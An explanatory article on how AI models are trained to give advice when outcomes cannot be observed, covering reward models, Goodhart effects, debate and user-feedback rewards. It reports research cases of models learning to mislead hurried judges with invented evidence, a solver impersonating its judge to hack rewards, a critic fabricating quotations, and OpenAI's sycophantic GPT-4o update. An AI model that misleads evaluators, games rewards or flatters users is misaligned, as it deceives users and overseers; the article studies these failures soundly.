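# How AI systems are trained to give advice when its results cannot be simulated

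## What a training signal is, and why advice does not supply one

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way but does not yet answer questions well. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, and much of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the training signal or reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

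A computer can calculate the reward for some tasks in a fraction of a second. But people also ask AI models whether to change careers, what to do about a symptom, how to price a product and how to vote. The quality of this advice depends on what happens to the person afterwards, which no computer can simulate. A developer who wants to train a model to give better advice therefore needs another source of reward.

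### From a score to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes the basic cycle. The model writes several answers to each of many questions, the algorithm makes answers like the good ones more likely, and the cycle repeats, often on the same questions. At each step, the algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that together determine the probability of every possible next word.

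Many versions of the method compare answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four programs for one task and two of them work. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives the working programs +0.5 and the broken ones −0.5, and the algorithm then raises the probability of the words in the working programs and lowers it for those in the broken ones. If all four programs work, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so many developers keep only problems that the model already solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

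The reward works best for code. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The tests run the function and check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. The reward is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The check takes almost no time or computation, gives the same result every time, and measures something very close to what the user wanted, a function that works.

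No such test exists for a letter of condolence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts human judgement in its place. People look at two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model on these choices, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. Its training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. After that it can score millions of answers that no person has read. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, so that the algorithm maximises

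expected reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance is a statistical measure called the KL divergence and β sets how tightly the penalty binds.

A reward model is also useful when the model that generates the answers isn't being trained. In best-of-N selection, that model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Because the generating model's parameters don't change, best-of-N is the simplest setting for testing how useful a given reward is.

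A reward model's score is a proxy, something measurable that developers reward in place of what they want. With advice, they want true utility, which is how much an answer benefits the person who receives it, whether or not anyone measures that benefit. Lambert describes the score as at best correlated with how well a model serves people in use. Over-optimisation means pushing such a proxy so far that true utility levels off or falls. Researchers have measured this effect and plotted it as curves.

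### One question about a café

Suppose an accountant with a steady salary and 60,000 dollars in savings asks a model whether she should leave her job and open a café, and the model generates two answers. Answer *a* encourages her on the grounds that her bookkeeping is an advantage most café owners lack and that she may regret never having tried, and it includes a plan for the first six months. Answer *b* discourages her on the grounds that margins are thin and her savings could be gone within a year, and it suggests testing the idea with a weekend market stall while she keeps her salary. Both answers are fluent and defensible. To train on this question, a developer needs to know which one should get the higher score.

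The café will not have a full year's accounts for perhaps eighteen months, by which time the developer may well have retired the model that gave the advice. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) treats this delay as a credit-assignment problem. As the wait grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, it gets harder to tell which earlier answer led to it, and training comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. One of the paper's examples is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once that the other person is probably just busy does no harm, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship, and ratings of single replies will not reflect that harm. A model that predicts the eventual outcome from an early part of the conversation could supply a provisional score, but somebody must still decide what outcome it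 should predict.

Even waiting for the results would not show which of two answers was better. Write U(*a*) for how well the accountant's life goes if she receives answer *a*, and U(*b*) for how well it goes if she receives answer *b*. The algorithm needs to know which is larger, but she receives only one answer. If it is *a*, then U(*b*) is a counterfactual, something that would have happened to the same person under different advice, and nobody ever observes it. Suppose she receives *a* and her café closes after fourteen months, but her old firm laid off its accountants in the meantime. Answer *a* may still have been the better advice, since she might have lost her job if she had stayed. Code does not have this problem, because a developer can run both programs on the same inputs.

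Randomisation can supply a missing counterfactual on average. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) recruited people struggling with decisions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and had them toss a coin to help decide. According to *Randomised experiment*, a summary by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, 22,500 people tossed a coin, and Levitt followed up two and six months later. The coin was necessary because people who make changes differ from people who don't. The working-paper version of *Heads or Tails* reports that those who made a change, whatever the coin had shown, were substantially happier later, but warns that this correlation need not be causal. They may have been more confident, or had better options waiting. The result of a coin toss does not depend on such differences. On important decisions, people whose toss favoured change were more likely to make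 the change, and they were happier six months later.

Nudging undecided people towards change seems to have had a positive effect on average. The effect may have been negative for the accountant, and no experiment could show whether it was. The coin toss also involved only two options, whereas answers from a language model differ in dozens of details, and a developer would want to know which of them helped.

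Luck also affects how people fare after taking advice. Suppose encouragement is the better advice for people in her position. Of every 100 people who receive it, 55 end up content, compared with 45 of every 100 who receive the discouraging answer. If we pick one person from each group, only the encouraged person is content in about 30 per cent of pairs, only the discouraged person is content in about 20 per cent, and the two fare alike in the remaining half. So in about two in five of the pairs whose outcomes differ, the person who received the worse advice fares better. A large enough sample averages this out, but the smaller the difference the developer hopes to detect, the larger the sample must be.

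The accountant's own decisions come in between as well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define a user's utility as a sum over the time after the conversation ends:

U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the person does then, θ is what she cares about, r is how good that moment is for her, and γ is a factor that can make later moments count for less. The model's answer is not in the sum, but it affects the sum through what she does next, such as which street she signs a lease on, whether she hires her cousin, and whether she gives up after a bad February. The same encouraging answer can have opposite results for two readers, and a terrible answer can do no damage because its reader ignored it.

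Even with a full record of both lives, people could disagree about which went better. With the café, the accountant might earn half as much, work sixty hours a week, see less of her children and be prouder of herself than she has ever been. Anderson and colleagues point out that philosophers have long disputed whether well-being is pleasant experience or something closer to flourishing, and that the two can diverge, as they do for a woman in labour or an athlete in training. They also ask whose interests should count, which in this case might include her husband's. Lambert adds that people's preferences drift over time and that a reward model reduces many dimensions of value to one number. More data would not resolve these problems, because someone still has to choose what the number stands for, and that choice is partly moral.

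### Persuasive advice and effective advice

A person's reaction to advice is available immediately, unlike the result. Advice is persuasive if the person agrees with it or acts on it, and effective if it makes her better off.

Measuring how much an answer persuades someone takes minutes. Before the conversation, the accountant rates how likely she is to open the café on a scale from 0 to 100, and says 40. After reading answer *a*, she says 65. A researcher who randomly assigns answer *a* or *b* to several hundred people with similar plans can compare the average change in each group and estimate the same afternoon how much more persuasive *a* is than *b*. Each group shows how the other would have responded, on average, to the other answer, and nobody needs to settle what a good life is. A click, a purchase or a thumbs-up serves the same purpose and is even easier to record.

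Whether advice persuades people is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for whether it helps them. Advice that nobody follows helps almost nobody, people know a good deal about their own circumstances, and a clear, well-reasoned answer is both easier to accept and more likely to be right, so among ordinary answers persuading and helping are probably positively correlated. But confidence, flattery and leaving out bad news also persuade, and Levitt's coin influenced people with no argument. Anderson and colleagues argue that in personal matters what people want to hear frequently differs from what would serve them best, and that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things. In a shop simulated by Liang and colleagues, training on customers' immediate satisfaction raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. Language models played the customers, so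 the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does with real people.

### What selecting on a proxy buys

How much good can a weak proxy do? Under simple assumptions the answer is exact. Measure both proxy P and utility U in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that across the possible answers to one question they are jointly normal (two bell curves with a straight-line relation between them) with correlation ρ. Then

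U = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

where ε is everything about utility that the proxy misses. Choosing an answer for its high P gives no information about ε, which therefore averages zero, so the expected utility of the chosen answer is ρ times its proxy score.

The highest of 16 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between proxy score and utility, ρ, is 0.3, choosing the best of 16 answers by proxy gains 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53 standard deviations of utility. This is a real improvement from a poor measure, but it is only 30 per cent of what a perfect judge would have gained from the same answers, and in roughly three questions out of ten the chosen answer is worse than average. Adding candidates helps slowly. The best of 1,000 has an average proxy score of about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a utility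 gain of about 0.97.

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores in the data at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21 per cent of the gain available from perfect selection, somewhat less than the 27 per cent the formula above gives.

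Only the lower correlation matters for choosing between answers to the same question, because most of the variation in scores lay between questions (74 per cent for the judge's scores and 81 per cent for the reference scores). A judge that gives low marks to every answer about opening a café and high marks to every answer about boiling an egg may agree well with the reference and still be no help with that choice. Reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the mean for its question should face the same limit, though Landesberg tested selection, not training.

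Some of the loss can be recovered. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21 to 61 per cent in a pairwise test. A stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget showed no such benefit. On a smaller sample, a newer judge, GPT-5.2, reached a within-question correlation of 0.70 and captured 69 per cent.

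For advice, a better judge solves only part of the problem, because the reference scores are based on the text of an answer and not on what happened to its reader. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.7 with people's ratings, the ratings correlate at 0.3 with utility, and the judge's scores are related to utility only through those ratings. The judge's correlation with utility is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the best-of-16 gain drops to 0.37. A judge that reproduced the ratings perfectly would raise the gain only to 0.53. Nobody knows the true correlation for advice about cafés, because measuring it would require the missing outcomes.

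Harder selection may be wasteful under these assumptions, but it can lower average utility only if one of them fails.

One candidate is the distribution of the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as utility plus error. If the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, utility keeps rising as selection for high proxy scores becomes stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, and expected utility falls back to that of a randomly chosen answer. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not prevent this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak effect when the error follows a bell curve, but under a power law, a common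 heavy-tailed distribution, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal.

Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models and found that their scores mostly appeared light-tailed. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main worry when the reward imitates human ratings. They could become one if developers based the reward for business advice on the resulting profits, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would limit the extremes, but the model would then learn to treat a bad year and a bankruptcy as the same result.

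The assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the goal is shakier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors accompany low values of the goal, and the goal is lowest exactly where the proxy is highest. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why utility declined in earlier experiments even though reward models seem light-tailed.

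Such a link could plausibly arise with advice. Suppose that one in a hundred answers to the accountant contains an invented figure, such as a claim that nine in ten new cafés in her city turn a profit in their first year. The invention raises the proxy by five standard deviations, because it is what she hoped to read, and lowers utility by one. For all other answers, proxy and utility still correlate at 0.3. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from a batch of 16 still gains about 0.3 standard deviations of utility on average, since most batches contain no invention. A batch of 100 contains at least one invention nearly two times in three, and an invention almost always wins when present, so the average result is a loss of about 0.3. Reinforcement learning would make the loss larger than selection does, because each win makes inventions more common in the next batch. Across a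 random sample of the original answers, proxy and utility would still correlate at about 0.22, so a developer who checked the proxy before using it would find it a little weak but see no other problem.

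## People who judge answers in a few minutes

The simplest way to score the accountant's two answers is to show them to someone and ask which is better. RLHF does this on a large scale, often with raters who spend only minutes on each answer. Researchers need to know the right answers already to find out how the raters' mistakes affect a model, so most of the evidence comes from reading comprehension, programming and mathematics.

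### Training a model to satisfy hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how highly it scores on a reward function that imitates such people's judgments. RLHF raises the reward score, and Wen and colleagues measured how it changed the answers' correctness and people's judgments of them.

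Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already identified the correct answer. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, twice. They used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments the first time, and a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena the other time.

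The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems with about 34 tests each. No large collection of human verdicts existed for it, so the researchers watched people check programs and found that they wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The training therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

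Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers about the passages. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Nobody told the judges whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

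| Training run | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It includes the paper's best-known results, which are rises of 24.1 points on passages and 18.3 points on programs. In the first run, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

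The judges kept up their effort after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on passages, as before, and spending slightly longer on programs. But reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary pace, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence looked authoritative and its arguments were consistent. Its programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but it was easier to read, and the judge found the mistake.

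Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

### What the developer would have seen without an answer key

Without known answers, the researchers would have seen only that approval rose by 6 to 14 points, which looks like success. Checking a few outputs by hand would not have helped much, because a developer reading quickly can be misled like a judge. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they adapted had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs.

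Because advice has no answer key, a developer could count how many raters approve of the café answers before and after training, but couldn't fill in the other two columns. If RLHF made advice more convincing but no better, the developer's ratings would still improve. Evidence about this risk therefore has to come from tasks with known answers, and its usefulness depends on how closely the judges in those tasks resemble people rating advice.

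### What the re-examination found

In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination of the experiment, on ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the original paper but found serious problems in its code.

On the passage task, the reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training was also given too little of the story, because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, it answered no for about 86 to 88 per cent of examples. In the critics' reruns, the model learned to choose A almost every time or B almost every time.

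The critics then fixed the version with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole story, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full text to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had ended near 50. They also ran the newer model with the text missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the decline in the original also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

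The problem was milder in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read.

The paper's first author told the critics that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other information to check the arguments against. They also wrote that the paper never mentions these limits. That claim is slightly too strong, because a table in the paper's appendix lists what the reward models received and the story is not on the list, though few readers would have noticed the omission.

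The human measurements still show that people who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after these particular models were trained. But the paper no longer shows that a competently built RLHF system has this effect, and 24 points is not a usable estimate of its size. The ICLR blog post did not repeat the human study, the run with the task-specific reward model, or the programming training, and there seems to be no later replication with human judges.

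They do accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, technically true but misleading statements and unverified claims became more common in a shopping test.

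When a reward model lacks the decisive information, the problem is harder to fix for advice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll could give theirs the story. The equivalent for the accountant would be a record of the next few years of her life, which does not exist at the time of training. The faulty experiment therefore resembles advice more closely than the repaired one does. The resemblance is only partial, because general knowledge about cafés helps in judging her prospects, while little outside a story reveals what happens in it. The run with the newer model also suggests that training with a reward model that lacks the decisive information may make the model no more accurate, but no worse either.

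### How far a reward model can be pushed

Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured changes during training. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against each proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

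Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the distance from the original model introduced earlier. The gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

best-of-N selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

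For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so we can calculate the gain for any number of answers. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. A developer who generated 60,000 answers would therefore get a worse result than with 16, even though the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

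Utility never turns down under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for the café. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty stopped the optimisation earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

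Newer work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as

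√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. K should therefore grow in step with log M. If it grows more slowly, the developer wastes some of the data, and if it grows faster, over-optimisation becomes a risk. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. Data helps slowly on this account. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the theoretical upper limit on the gain by only about 8 per cent, even if every comparison is relevant to every question.

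All three studies used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work. For advice, the larger gap is between the labels a reward model learns from and what people really want. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't cover this gap, only the one between the reward model and its labels. A developer who found the exact peak of the café curve would know where raters approve most, but the benefit to the accountant might have peaked much earlier or never risen.

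### Giving the judge a critic

The main way to address these problems is to help the judge. A second model can critique an answer, or two models can debate, each defending a different answer while the judge decides. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Supporters of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is capable.

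Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this during training at Google DeepMind. One model solved mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged the exchange. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement and never showed them to the judge.

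Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy was falling while its reward rose. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. A developer without an answer key could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop, so the stability probably matters more than the two-point gain.

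The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

A critic helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy. In the other two, it made no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique produced nearly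 all the benefit, so developers may not need a long debate.

Results with human judges are less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3 to 48.8). Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so individual judges were only 7.6 points above chance after a debate. Among weaker AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

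In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 per cent accuracy on disputed factual claims after a debate, again higher than after consultancy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts, raters who saw an AI model's verdict and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Raters who saw a debate did about as well as unaided raters, perhaps because they ignored the debate.

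Style also influences human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases. This moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training a model to win debates would encourage it to find such rhetoric by itself.

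### Where no correct answer exists

Every gain in accuracy from a critic or a debate was measured on questions with known answers. This was partly by design. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the aim as getting reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the gains transfer to tasks without checkable answers. They warn that judges may find it much harder on such tasks to tell sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk.

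Some of the benefit of critiques should carry over to advice, because advice contains facts. In the earlier example, a rare invented claim about new cafés' profits turned the gain from choosing the best of 100 answers into a loss. If a critic enabled the judge to reject nine in ten of the answers containing that claim, choosing the best of 100 would instead raise utility by about 0.6 standard deviations. A critic could also point out that an answer ignores the accountant's rent or contradicts what she said about her savings. For errors like these, critiques look like one of the more promising ways to improve ratings of advice.

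They help much less with the questions that remain once the facts are right. Whether she should try a market stall first depends on events that have not happened and on how much she values security. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic must be a better judge than the rater, and nobody knows whether that is true for such questions. They suggest checking this before relying on debate, but the check requires known answers.

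The critic's reward could also distort the advice. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. The judge can still accept a correct proof by checking the disputed step. But nearly all advice has a real drawback, so a critic could raise a true objection either to opening the café or to staying in the job. Training might then favour cautious answers that commit to little. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

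A debate between two recommendations would avoid that bias, since both would face criticism. But the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a study that used subjective questions, points to another bias. If the pattern holds for advice, the side the model already favoured would tend to win the café debate, and the developer would have no answer key to check whether the model was right.

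## Thumbs and hearts from users at OpenAI and Meta

The raters in those experiments had little at stake, whereas the accountant has 60,000 dollars at stake and knows things about herself that no rater could learn in ten minutes. When ChatGPT answers her, she can press a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and in Meta's assistant she can react with a heart. Developers get huge numbers of these reactions for free from the people the advice is for. But she reacts soon after reading the answer, long before she has signed a lease, and she may have been hoping for a particular answer.

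Training on such reactions can therefore encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users when the evidence does not warrant it. Anderson and colleagues distinguish it from emotional support. An assistant supports the accountant when it tells her that it is natural to be tired of her job, but if it adds that her business plan is therefore sound, it endorses a plan that may not deserve it. If she gives a thumbs-up to an answer that does both, it is unclear which part she liked.

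### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI already used these reactions routinely to teach its models how to behave, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode.

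OpenAI's early assessment is that each of these changes may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

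Adding a second reward can reduce the influence of the first, even if nobody alters the first. Suppose that the primary reward gives the discouraging answer about the café 0.6 and the encouraging one 0.5, while a reward based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a share *w* of the total and the primary reward makes up the rest, the encouraging answer gets the higher total when *w* exceeds 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

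Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

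The A/B test was a poor check on a reward based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure things like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the reward makes a model more flattering, and flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, the flattery will look like an improvement in the test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it.

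By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some updates first. In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

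Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither statement includes a comparison in which only that reward differed. Meta has published such a comparison for hearts.

### How Meta trained a model to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users could press and hold a message to choose a heart, and did so for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers considered hearts clearly positive and, though rare, plentiful enough to train on.

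They labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and assembled a million examples, including up to ten turns of the conversation before each message. They raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent, because a model that sees one heart in a thousand messages has little to learn from. At the natural rate, 100,000 hearts represent roughly 100 million messages. A small language model then learned to output *p*, the probability of a heart, by minimising

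−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label. The loss is small when *p* is high for messages with hearts and low for the others. Han and colleagues call the resulting reward model P[Love].

Ordinary reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, but a heart applies to a single message. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 3 per cent. However, those labels came from people who had judged every pair. On Meta AI, a message with no heart, labelled 0, may have been bad, or the reader may have loved it but never react to anything.

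The researchers next checked whether P[Love] could predict live user behaviour. They had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, averaged the predicted scores for each version, and compared the averages with changes in the rate of hearts in past A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. This is strong evidence that P[Love] can predict which of two assistants will collect more hearts. It is weaker evidence that P[Love] can predict which of two answers the accountant would prefer, because averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the noise in individual scores.

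Finally, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, learned from trained annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. At each step, the model generated four answers and learned from the highest-scoring one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

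| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent although many come from the same person. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

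Helpfulness scores fell as heart reactions increased. Han and colleagues report losses of 4 and 16 per cent, but percentages mean little here because only differences between the scores matter. On the usual scale for such reward models, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would be expected to prefer the baseline's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons. In the introduction, the researchers claim gains of up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results for the aggressive version do not support that claim.

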